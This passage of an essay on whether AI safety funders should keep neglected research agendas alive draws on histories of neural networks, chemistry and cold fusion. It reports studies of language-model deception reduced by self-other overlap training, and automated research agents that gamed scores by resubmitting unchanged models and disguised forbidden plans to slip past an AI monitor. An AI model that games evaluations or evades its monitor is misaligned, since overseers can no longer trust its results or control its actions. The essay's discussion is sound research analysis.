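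Software had a similar effect, because until the mid-1990s AI students were expected to know LISP or Prolog, which suited logic but made neural networks awkward to write. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* quotes a 1989 magazine article that credited the revival of neural networks to cheap memory, faster computers and better learning rules.

The two explanations apply to different years. In 1969 researchers most obviously lacked a method for training several layers, which was largely a mathematical problem they could have studied on small examples. By the late 1980s they had such methods, but a lack of computing power held them back for another two decades. More money in 1970 might have produced the mathematics sooner, but it could not have produced the successes of 2012. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the Office of Naval Research,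 thought that a large perceptron would have been pointless with the technology of the time.

This makes the usual lesson too simple. American funders were probably right not to build Rosenblatt a giant machine, but they probably should have supported more people working on a question that Minsky and Papert themselves considered open. Nobody can say how many years the field lost as a result. Hooker admits that it is hard to model whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

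Her argument also applies to agendas that survive. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) argues that the hardware lottery can speed up research suited to current machines, as it did for deep learning, but can delay ideas that need different ones. Hooker's example is capsule networks, an alternative design for computer vision that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the chips used for AI. An AI safety agenda that needed an unusual kind of network would face the same handicap, and its slow progress would be weak evidence against the idea.

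Funders who move money from one approach to another can also leave it there too long. In 1981 Japan launched a ten-year, $850 million programme to build a new generation of computers. Hooker lists it among the projects that favoured logic programming and suited neural networks poorly. Olazaran notes that symbolic AI was by then having trouble with speech, pattern recognition and common-sense reasoning. For a funder in 1981, reducing the dominant approach's share of funding would have mattered more than finding the right rival.

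### Rival systems in nineteenth-century chemistry

Early nineteenth-century chemists could measure that one gram of hydrogen combines with eight grams of oxygen to form water, but they could not see how many atoms of each were in a molecule. An oxygen atom weighed eight times as much as a hydrogen atom if the formula was HO, and sixteen times as much if it was H₂O. They needed the formula to work out the atomic weights, and the atomic weights to work out the formula. Until they resolved this circularity, they could not settle the weights on which Prout's hypothesis depended.

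In *Is Water H2O?* (2012), the philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes how chemists used several systems at once. Some chemists relied only on the weights of combining substances, which was enough for chemical analysis. Others started from the volumes of gases, what electricity could separate, or which atoms could replace one another in a compound. Each system needed some extra assumption and gave results that the others could not easily get.

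By the 1860s chemists had largely agreed on the atomic weights and formulas we use today. The concept of valency, the number of links an atom can form with others, was important because it helped chemists combine the systems. The formulas they reached by studying substitution matched those from gas volumes well enough, and this agreement was good evidence because the methods had different weaknesses. If everyone had used gas volumes from the start, chemists would have had no second method to compare the results with.

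Chang describes a similar case in electrolysis, the use of an electric current to produce hydrogen and oxygen from water. Chemists who believed that the current split water molecules had to explain why the two gases appeared inches apart, at different wires. Some thought that electricity carried one of the gases invisibly through the water. Others imagined chains of molecules between the wires, with each molecule exchanging atoms with the next. Johann Ritter denied that water split and held that electricity combined with it to make each gas.

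Chemists did not settle on one view for decades. In the 1880s Svante Arrhenius proposed that some molecules in a solution separate into charged particles on their own. Chang argues that Arrhenius needed ideas from three earlier systems. Jöns Jacob Berzelius supplied the charged particles, Michael Faraday freed chemists from thinking of the process as simple electrical attraction, and Rudolf Clausius contributed the idea that molecules come apart spontaneously. If chemists had kept only one of these systems and dropped the others, Chang thinks, Arrhenius could not have made his breakthrough in the form and by the route that he did.

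That last claim leaves open whether someone would have found another route. By Chang's own account, chemists suppressed Ritter's system and still reached the modern theory. The history therefore supports keeping several working systems, but it doesn't show that every rival was necessary.

Chemists also had advantages that many AI safety agendas lack. Their systems were useful in the laboratory long before anyone could combine them, so there was reason to keep each one even if it turned out to be wrong. Chemists could also wait, because continued disagreement about the formula for water in 1850 would not cause a disaster.

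### Reopening cold fusion

In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion on a laboratory bench. They had used a palladium electrode to pass a current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. They reported more heat than any chemical reaction could explain. Many laboratories tried to repeat the experiment and failed, and within months most physicists had dismissed the claim. Researchers who kept working on it risked their reputations.

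Google began funding a new investigation of cold fusion in 2015. It involved about 30 researchers at several institutions and cost about $10 million. Curtis Berlinguette and colleagues reported in *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (*Nature*, 2019) that they had found no evidence of the effect.

The group tested three kinds of claim. It heated metal powders in hydrogen and found no excess heat in 420 tests. It fired pulses of deuterium at palladium but did not find as much tritium, a product of fusion, as earlier researchers had claimed. It also tried to fill palladium with as much deuterium as advocates thought necessary, but could not make stable samples at the highest concentrations.

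How much a null result should change people's minds depends on how likely the experiment was to detect a real effect. Suppose someone gave cold fusion a 1% chance of being real. If the programme would have detected a real effect 95% of the time, its failure should lower that chance to about 0.05%:

0.01 × 0.05 / (0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99) ≈ 0.0005

If the experiment would have detected the effect only half the time, the chance falls only to about 0.5%. The work on powders is closer to the first case. The attempt to fill palladium is closer to the second, because the group could not fully create the conditions it wanted to test.

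The researchers also built better instruments for measuring heat under extreme conditions and learned more about how metals absorb hydrogen. In 2025 Berlinguette's laboratory reported that electrochemically loading palladium with deuterium raised the rate of ordinary fusion under bombardment by about 15%. The device used far more energy than it released, and the result did not vindicate the 1989 claim.

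Spending ten million dollars to re-examine a possible new source of energy was reasonable, though the same amount would be a large part of many AI safety budgets. The original rejection took little time or money and, as far as anyone can tell, was correct. Dropping alternatives would look much better if histories of science included more cases like this one.

### What kind of variety each field kept

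These cases differ in what people were varying. Adam Shimi, who has written about how alignment researchers could learn from the history of science, distinguishes four levels of pluralism. A single researcher or tradition can use many methods. A field can try several approaches to the same precisely stated problem. It can state the problem precisely in several ways, which Shimi calls operationalisation. Its members can also work on different problems.

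Scientists who study the distant past often combine different approaches to one question. To reconstruct a human sacrifice at the Maya city of Tikal, one team used damage to the bones, chemical traces of where the victims came from, buildings, images and missionaries' reports. The Google group did something similar on a smaller scale when it investigated one claim through three lines of experiment and measured both heat and nuclear products.

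In chemistry, the rival accounts of electrolysis were also different approaches to the same question: why the gases appeared at separate electrodes. The systems of atomic weights were different operationalisations, meaning that they made the same vague problem precise in different ways. Some chemists defined atoms by their weights, and others by what could be substituted in a compound.

The two sides in the perceptron dispute disagreed partly about approaches, but also about which problem they were trying to solve. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, answered Minsky and Papert by pointing out that people, like perceptrons, can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots. Someone modelling human perception would therefore see the perceptron's failure as correct behaviour, while someone who wanted a capable machine would see it as failure at an easy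 task.

Shimi expects variety to be most useful in approaches and operationalisations. Several approaches make sense when evidence lies in several places, and several operationalisations make sense when more than one is productive. When neither condition holds, one method may be enough. His example is comparative linguistics, which used a single method to reconstruct features of the lost ancestor of the Indo-European languages.

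Shimi distrusts variety in the problem itself. If researchers can choose among many problems, they will drift towards the easier ones. This does little harm if the aim is to learn more about the world, but it is dangerous if one particular problem has to be solved. Shimi thinks alignment is such a problem, for much the same reason that Wentworth worries about streetlighting. He adds that such variety might sometimes help, though he had trouble finding an example in the history of science.

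Neural networks may be the example Shimi was looking for. After 1969 the approach survived largely because people used it to study memory and the brain, where its failure to produce useful machines mattered less. They later brought it back to AI. An AI safety agenda could survive the same way in mathematics, economics or neuroscience. But nobody in the 1970s was relying on those researchers to build AI by a certain date, so the example doesn't remove Shimi's worry. Moving to another field can preserve an idea without helping to solve the original problem in time.

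### Do alignment researchers build on one another's work?

A field that keeps many alternatives risks fragmentation. In 2023 Nate Soares argued that alignment researchers do not seem to "stack", meaning that adding more of them does not speed up the work in proportion. In his experience, newcomers who could make progress tended to start their own direction instead of advancing someone else's. If so, ten more researchers may produce ten more agendas, each progressing about as slowly as the existing ones. Soares concluded that alignment would probably need a lot of time, which money and recruits could not replace.

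One reader replied that he had generalised from an unusual part of the field. Several groups were already working on interpretability and on overseeing capable AI systems, and both areas had grown. The reader expected the problem to shrink as AI advanced, because clearer evidence would show which directions were worth pursuing and theoretical ideas would turn into experiments that people could divide among themselves. Some of the isolation might also be a coordination failure that people could fix. The reader's own policy was to judge independently which agendas were plausible, then defer to others when choosing among them.

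The reply also suggested that if someone has pursued a direction for years and persuaded nobody to join, the direction may not be very productive. Failure to recruit is some evidence of this, but recruitment also depends on money and on what newcomers learn in their first course. Rosenblatt's work looked hopeless by this test in 1970, when he had lost his allies at other institutions. The test would also have been right about many projects that are now forgotten.

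Evidence from 2025 and 2026 partly supports both sides. By Arb Research's counts, sparse autoencoders and iterative alignment attract far more work than agent foundations or debate. The field therefore shows signs of both consolidation and fragmentation, and closing the smallest agendas would free few people to work on the others.

The large number of papers on sparse autoencoders confirms that many people can work in parallel on one empirical agenda, but it does not show that their results build on one another. That agenda had a standard set of benchmarks, which most agendas lack, yet Chanin's audit found that few of its scores reliably distinguished similar designs. Researchers who rely on the other scores may each report an improvement without anyone knowing whether the method has improved. Agent foundations has even less to measure a contribution against, because researchers do not agree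 on its basic concepts.

Nobody seems to have measured how much AI safety work is duplicated, and the surveys by Arb Research and by O'Brien and colleagues did not cover this. The renamed agendas in the Graveyard suggest that some people restart old work without knowing it. But duplication can be useful. While Google DeepMind's team was finding weaknesses in probes based on sparse autoencoders, Kantamneni and colleagues were finding similar ones on other datasets. The two results together were more convincing than either alone. Duplication is wasteful mainly when neither group knows about the other, because then nobody compares the results.

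Neural network researchers had this problem in the 1970s. Anderson, who organised a small meeting with Hinton in California in 1979, told Olazaran that people "were really doing the same thing, but they didn't know it". A research group formed two years later, and small meetings followed about once a year until 1984. One participant remembered them as among the most fruitful he had attended. For this to work, the researchers only had to find out what the others were doing, without closing any agendas. That would also be a sensible first step for researchers on small AI safety agendas that share a problem.

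### The cases that history leaves out

Stories of wrongly neglected ideas are easy to find because those ideas were later vindicated. Ideas that were rightly dropped usually leave a few papers and an expired grant, and historians have little reason to write about them. Because of this survivorship bias, someone who learns from famous cases will overestimate how often neglected ideas turn out to be right.

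An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose scientists drop 1,000 ideas, ten of which are correct. Historians write about nine of the correct ideas but only ten of the other 990, mostly spectacular failures such as cold fusion. A reader would then know of 19 dropped ideas, nine of them correct, and might conclude that nearly half of all dropped ideas deserved another chance, when only 1% did.

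The literature on neural networks has a selection bias. Olazaran explains that the controversy especially interested him because the losing side reopened it two decades later. That is a good reason to study a case closely, but a case chosen for that reason can't be used to estimate how often losers come back. Hooker likewise chose her examples to show that hardware can delay good ideas, and Chang chose episodes in which rival systems contributed to a later success.

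People who handled grants saw more of the failures. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the Office of Naval Research for decades, told Olazaran that he had often heard researchers say that one more year and "just one more million dollars" would have been enough. He thought that most programmes made 80% or 90% of the progress they would ever make within a few years. His figure is an impression, but he had watched projects of every kind, including ones that no historian has written about.

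Even Rosenblatt's own projects had mixed results. While working on perceptrons, he also tested whether memories could pass from one rat to another and studied how to detect distant planets by measuring the light of stars. Astronomers later found thousands of planets by watching stars dim, but the research on memory transfer produced no comparable success. A historian of AI would have no reason to mention either project, so readers hear only about the perceptron.

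The historical cases are still useful despite the bias. One example is enough to refute the claim that experts never drop a good idea, and a detailed history can show how such a mistake happens. The reception of *Perceptrons* shows how readers can treat a proof about a simple system as a verdict on a whole approach. A reviewer can look for that error in AI safety without knowing how common it is. But we can't use these cases to estimate what proportion of dropped agendas deserve to come back, which a funder needs to know to decide how much to spend on alternatives.

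To estimate that proportion, someone would have to choose the sample before knowing the results. A funder could list every project it refused or stopped supporting in a given year, along with those it continued, which would show whether it kept some projects too long. Judges who did not know which projects had kept their funding would then decide, by criteria written in advance, which ideas had proved useful. They would also need to record what each project cost and why any abandoned idea revived. If it revived because of a new instrument, as neural networks partly did, steady funding might have achieved little before then.

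Funding affects success, so an idea that lost its money may look worse than it was. Comparing projects that narrowly won funding with those that narrowly missed it would help, because the two groups should have been about equally promising. Judges would also need to wait a long time to see the results.

Arb Research compiled its 2023 list of agendas before anyone knew how they would turn out, so the list could serve as a small sample chosen without hindsight. Three years later, it is still too early to use it. Anyone who had checked on the perceptron in 1972, three years after Minsky and Papert's book, would have recorded it as an idea that researchers were right to drop.

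## Keeping minority and fringe agendas alive at low cost

Since nobody knows what proportion of dropped agendas deserve to come back, a funder can't work out how much to spend on alternatives. But a funder can keep an agenda alive without paying a full team. A yearly conference keeps its researchers in touch, and a good written record lets a newcomer find the idea after those researchers have left. The cheaper options preserve less, so restarting the work takes longer.

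### Money for neglected work

AE Studio prototypes alignment ideas it considers neglected. According to 80,000 Hours' *AE Studio*, the company funds much of this work through its commercial software business, so its researchers can start on an idea without first persuading a foundation.

AE Studio argues that most plausible directions are unexplored, while people and money concentrate on "a handful of consensus agendas". On this argument, researchers who keep improving a familiar approach may get stuck at a local maximum and never find a better approach. The company therefore tries many ideas, each with only a small chance of mattering.

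Suppose each of 20 ideas has a 2% chance of working. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is about 33% (1 − 0.98²⁰). Now suppose all 20 depend on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being true, and each idea has an independent 20% chance of working if the assumption is true. Each idea still has a 2% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to about 10% (0.1 × (1 − 0.8²⁰)). The ideas also need a strict test, because if a useless idea has a 10% chance of passing, the 20 ideas will produce about two false successes on average and only 0.4 real ones.

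*The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, the entry on the company in Arb Research's Shallow Review, estimates that 15 people work on the programme full-time and lists three outputs. The company also reports newspaper articles, policy work in Washington and a technique that a US defence procurement marketplace has approved for possible contracts.

One of the three outputs concerns self-other overlap, a method with few adherents and an unusual origin in neuroscience. Neuroscientists have found that extremely altruistic people show more overlap in how their brains represent themselves and others. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, tried to produce something similar in language models. They gave a model pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the model or a man called Bob was planning a theft, and trained it to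 have more similar internal activations for the two prompts in each pair.

The models were then tested on a story in which Bob, a burglar, asks where a valuable object is, and the model plays a character who also wants to steal it. After fine-tuning, deceptive answers fell from 74% to 17% in the smallest of three models, and from 100% to 9% and 3% in the larger two. Asking the models to be honest had made almost no difference. All the fine-tuning took about 65 minutes on one graphics processor, so testing an unusual idea can take very little computing time.

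The test was narrow, since both the training prompts and the main test were about theft and recommending a room. In a treasure-hunt story, the larger models completely stopped deceiving Bob, but the smallest still deceived him almost every time. The baseline, an instruction to be honest, was also weak. Ordinary fine-tuning on honest answers would have been a stronger baseline, and a follow-up project later tried to get the same effect that way.

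One critic thought the whole proposal was fundamentally flawed because a useful assistant has to keep its own wants separate from the user's. A person who asks an AI system for a sandwich doesn't want the system to make itself one. Carauleanu and colleagues found that their models could still tell where Bob believed an object was with at least 95% accuracy, but that test didn't measure whether the models could tell their own wants from someone else's.

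The programme looks for methods that improve safety and capability together, on the theory that developers will keep such methods as their models improve. Self-other overlap did not clearly meet this standard, because the two larger models scored slightly lower on a general test afterwards. The standard is also odd for neglected work, because AI companies already have a reason to pay for methods that make models more capable. A method that makes models safer but somewhat less capable is more likely to need outside money.

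Commercial funding can also fail by drawing researchers towards work that sells. One founder who tried to build safety tools outside the large companies found that most of the for-profit safety work investors would fund was security software, and wrote that non-profits had to convince what was effectively one big funder. A company with its own income does not have to convince that funder, but it can sustain neglected agendas only while the business does well and its owners stay interested. Grants can spread the risk. *Reducing LLM deception at scale with self-other overlap fine-tuning* (Carauleanu, de Lucena and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that self-other overlap also had support from the Foresight Institute's AI safety grants.

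### Training people to start new agendas

Funding for neglected agendas helps only if researchers propose them. In 2022 Adam Shimi, then at the alignment company Conjecture, ran an incubator called Refine to produce researchers with radically different agendas of their own. He argued in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* that newcomers wrongly believed they had to master mathematics and philosophy or have a background in machine learning. He also said they had trouble getting feedback, because most feedback came from asking other researchers and newcomers didn't yet know them.

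Shimi reported the outcomes for the programme's five participants in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*. Two were pursuing their own ideas, though these were not radically different from established ones, and one was still developing an idea. Another had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the last wanted more training before working on alignment. Shimi judged that none of the five met the programme's own target.

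He blamed the recruitment first. He had advertised on websites and chat groups connected with effective altruism and the rationalist community, where he would not find linguists or sociologists. He thought the selection process had given too little weight to whether people could generate ideas, change their minds and cope with working alone. He also thought the programme should have started with an overview of existing research and exercises in finding flaws in it.

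Five people are too few to show that the approach cannot work. If each participant had a 10% chance of producing a radically new agenda, there would be a 59% chance that all five failed (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). One person who knew the programme thought Shimi's verdict was harsh because even a well-run incubator should expect mostly variations on existing approaches. They also thought Refine had been far too short.

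The participants wrote about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and all said they would highly recommend the programme. Shimi still did not plan to run a second cohort. He said the programme mainly took up his own time, which he thought he could use better on research. He had also come to distrust the goal, because training people to find new directions leaves the next generation to work out what would solve alignment.

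Other training programmes had grown in the meantime, and Shimi expected MATS to take up some of Refine's ideas. A reader doubted MATS would fill the same gap, because it assigned each participant to a mentor and, as far as the reader could tell, strongly favoured people with existing work or connections in AI safety. Shimi agreed that reaching very different people was the main thing MATS would probably not do.

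### A separate venue

Researchers with an unusual agenda also need colleagues who understand it well enough to find mistakes. ILIAD, a conference on the mathematical side of alignment, first met in Berkeley in 2024, with confirmed speakers including Scott Garrabrant, Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth. It met again in August 2025, and ILIAD's *Announcing* invited 150 to 200 people to a third meeting in August 2026. Tickets are free and some participants can get help with travel, so a researcher without an employer or a grant can attend. Participants propose and lead their own sessions, so they don't have to persuade a committee that their topic is important.

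A five-day meeting costs much less than paying its participants for a year, and it can show people that they are working on the same problem, as the small neural network meetings of the early 1980s did. But it does not pay anyone to continue afterwards. The field may also miss a serious flaw if its work is judged only by people who share its assumptions. Published papers help outsiders check the work, and the copy of the conference's website in Longterm Wiki's *ODYSSEY* shows that the 2025 meeting had proceedings and put its submissions online.

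The conference's 2026 programme covers agent foundations along with debate and scalable oversight, which have more support from AI companies. Adding these two subjects makes the conference less of a refuge for minority work, but it also brings in people who might use a theorem or explain why it doesn't help them.

### Negative results and a record of dormant agendas

When funding ends, researchers can still leave a useful account of what they tried. Shimi's retrospective is a good example, although it describes a training programme. It gives the original target, the result, the likely causes and what remains untested. It also provides a usable revival condition, though Shimi didn't call it one, because someone who could recruit from linguistics or sociology and had time to run a longer course would have a reason to try again.

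A condition for reviving a research agenda should name a finding that other people could recognise. Google DeepMind's team was vague about what would make it return to sparse autoencoders. A condition for self-other overlap could be much more specific. If its developers abandoned it because of the sandwich objection, they could write that the method should be reconsidered if someone uses it to train a model that deceives less and still serves users whose wants differ from its own. They could also publish the questions for testing such a model.

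Writing up an abandoned agenda takes a few days, but the researchers have often moved to another job, where a negative result rarely helps them. A funder could withhold the last part of each grant until the researchers deliver a short closing report on what they tried, which assumption failed, what they never tested and what would justify resuming the work. They would have to write it before they knew whether the idea would look good again, so it would be harder for them to change their account later.

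Separate reports are easy to lose, so someone has to collect them. The Graveyard list is a start, but it rarely gives reasons. Arb Research's compilers spent two hours per entry on their survey. At that rate, a record of 50 dormant agendas would take 100 hours a year, or less than three weeks of one person's time. Much of that time should go on checking whether any revival conditions have been met, because a finding in another field could otherwise satisfy one without anybody noticing.

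Such a record would fail if its maintainer left or if readers couldn't trust it. Compilers can easily make mistakes on subjects they don't know well, so former members of each agenda should check its entry. Even an accurate record would omit much of what experienced researchers know, such as which experiments are harder than they look and which promising proofs always break down. For an agenda that would be slow to relearn, a funder might pay one former member to spend a day a week answering questions and reviewing new work.

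### Which new proposals to let in

Deciding whether to keep an agenda is easier than deciding whether to admit one, because an existing agenda has a record. New proposals have none, so people often judge them by whether they seem "fringe". This can mean that few people support the idea, which is no reason to exclude it from a scheme meant to help neglected work. It can also mean that the idea starts from unusual assumptions, as self-other overlap does. Such assumptions may make the idea less likely to succeed, but they also make it less likely to fail along with other agendas.

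The third meaning is that the proposal makes no claims anyone could check. This is a good reason to refuse funding, because no result could show the funder that the grant had been a mistake. Experiments are one way to check a claim, but a mathematician can also propose to prove a theorem, and a philosopher can propose to show that two familiar requirements conflict. Someone whose idea is still too vague to check might deserve a conversation or a small grant to make it precise.

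Researchers who discussed Shimi's call for more variety suggested that a proposal should also have to include a plausible account of how the work would reduce the risk from AI. One of them warned that deliberately pushing for variety could produce strange ideas from people who had stopped thinking carefully too early. But the same person didn't want to require every idea to overcome all the known difficulties, because a flawed proposal may still contain a useful part. Together, these points suggest asking applicants which difficulty they hope to help with and what result would show that they were wrong.

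Language models have made filtering harder because anyone can now produce a fluent proposal in minutes, while a reader may need hours to find the flaw. Forums such as LessWrong therefore restrict text written by language models. This protects readers' time, but it also affects newcomers who use a model because they write poorly in English or have nobody to help them.

Every selection process tends to favour familiar ideas, because reviewers can more easily imagine how those would work. The reader who compared Refine with MATS accepted that past work and recommendations are useful signals, but not for a programme meant to produce uncorrelated ideas. A funder could reduce the bias by reserving a few small grants for proposals on which reviewers strongly disagree. Ranking by average score would usually eliminate these proposals, even though one reviewer may have seen something the others missed.

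### Whether AI agents make retention cheaper

All these methods take people's time away from other work. If AI agents could do some of the research, a field could keep more agendas alive. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on ten failures that researchers can already measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks.

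For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each repeatedly proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it and submitted its code to an AI monitor for approval. The agent then trained a small model for about 30 minutes and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agents shared their results and code on a forum.

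The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A method that raised a score from 0.6 to 0.8 would get 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. The researchers took the geometric mean of the benchmark scores for each failure, so a method that left any benchmark unimproved scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

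The agents made progress on all ten failures. In every case, their leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark they had never seen. The gains persisted when the researchers applied selected methods to models up to 4.7 times as large. Those methods also beat the baseline in almost all of the longer simulated conversations.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours to propose an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. This comparison favours the agents, because people could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, and because the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck.

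Agents still cost much less per hour than researchers. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the graphics processors, while the study paid researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours therefore cost about $960, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of one researcher's time. At these prices, a field could retest a dormant method every time a new model appeared. If the record of the agenda included a working test, an agent could automatically check whether the condition for reviving it had been met.

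The study also gives some evidence that a shared record helps. When the researchers removed the forum in an experiment on sycophancy, the agents' score fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Removing the literature survey lowered the score from 29.4% to 20.7%. The researchers ran each condition only once, so the differences could be partly due to chance.

Without instructions, though, the agents would not have kept minority agendas alive. For each failure, they mostly used one training method, usually the one that dominated the literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95% trained it to prefer better answers over worse ones. Agents that read the same papers will tend to work on whatever is already popular.

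People can push agents toward different ideas. In two further runs, a second AI model accepted only proposals it rated as novel. The resulting methods did at least as well on the benchmarks, but in simulated conversations one did much better than the usual method and the other did worse. The researchers also started 30 runs from the human ideas, and these performed about as well as runs in which the agents chose their own. A funder could therefore assign agents to a neglected idea without expecting to lose much, although the agents in this experiment could abandon the human idea after trying it.

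Someone also has to watch for cheating, which the researchers detected in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. In a few, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor. Agents that hid their cheating better could revive a useless agenda with a false success.

### Agendas without a score

The agents needed benchmarks to improve on, and many minority agendas have none. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith divides research by how people judge it. Some work only has to raise a number. "Normal science" is less simple, but experiments or proofs can still correct it. In conceptual research, people have to judge an argument by thinking about it, without seeing the answer afterwards. Carlsmith thinks it isn't yet clear that conceptual research will be much harder to automate. But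 he worries most about people failing to tell good work from bad in this category, because humans have a poor record of agreeing on conceptual questions.

His examples of conceptual research include efforts to formalise agency. He counts mathematics as normal science, so an AI agent might do part of the work in agent foundations by proving theorems that others can check. But critics of the agenda doubt that its definitions of an agent describe the systems companies will build, and a correct proof doesn't show that they do.

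Carlsmith is still fairly optimistic. He thinks agents could first do large amounts of experimental work and use it to improve how people judge arguments. For example, they could plant subtle errors in philosophical papers and measure whether AI assistance helps readers find them. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute are more worried. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), they argue that agents trained to win human approval will make the mistakes reviewers are least likely to catch. Agents with the same training may also make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them could provide much less variety than you would expect. The paper lists choosing which directions to pursue among the tasks where human judgement is unreliable. If so, agents that learn from that judgement shouldn't decide which agendas to retire.

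Other sciences provide some evidence of how automation affects the variety of research. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but papers that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics and clustered in areas with plenty of data. Most of the tools were older than today's language models, and the study cannot show that AI alone caused the narrowing.

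*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found, by contrast, that research using AI tended to be more novel, though this depended on how scientists used it. Both findings can be true, because each paper can combine ideas in a new way while the field as a whole studies fewer subjects.

In AI safety, the effect could be much larger than 4.63%, because automation changes the relative cost of agendas. At the rates in Chen and colleagues' study, $100,000 buys 25,000 hours of an agent's work or about 670 hours of a researcher's. Agendas with good benchmarks can use agents now, while other agendas still depend mostly on people. A funder who ranks agendas by results per dollar will move money to those with good benchmarks, even if the agendas' relative chances of making very capable AI safe haven't changed. In Wentworth's story, agents could do much of Bob's work on debate but wouldn't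 help Alice with hers.

A foundation that saves money by using AI agents on measurable problems such as sycophancy could instead spend the savings on people who work on problems without a benchmark, and compare their proposals only with one another. Automating those subjects would also require some of these people. Carlsmith points out that alignment is a young field, with few examples of good work and few experts who can give feedback to an AI system. If the last researchers in agent foundations leave before AI agents can do the work, nobody may be left who can tell whether the agents are doing it well.
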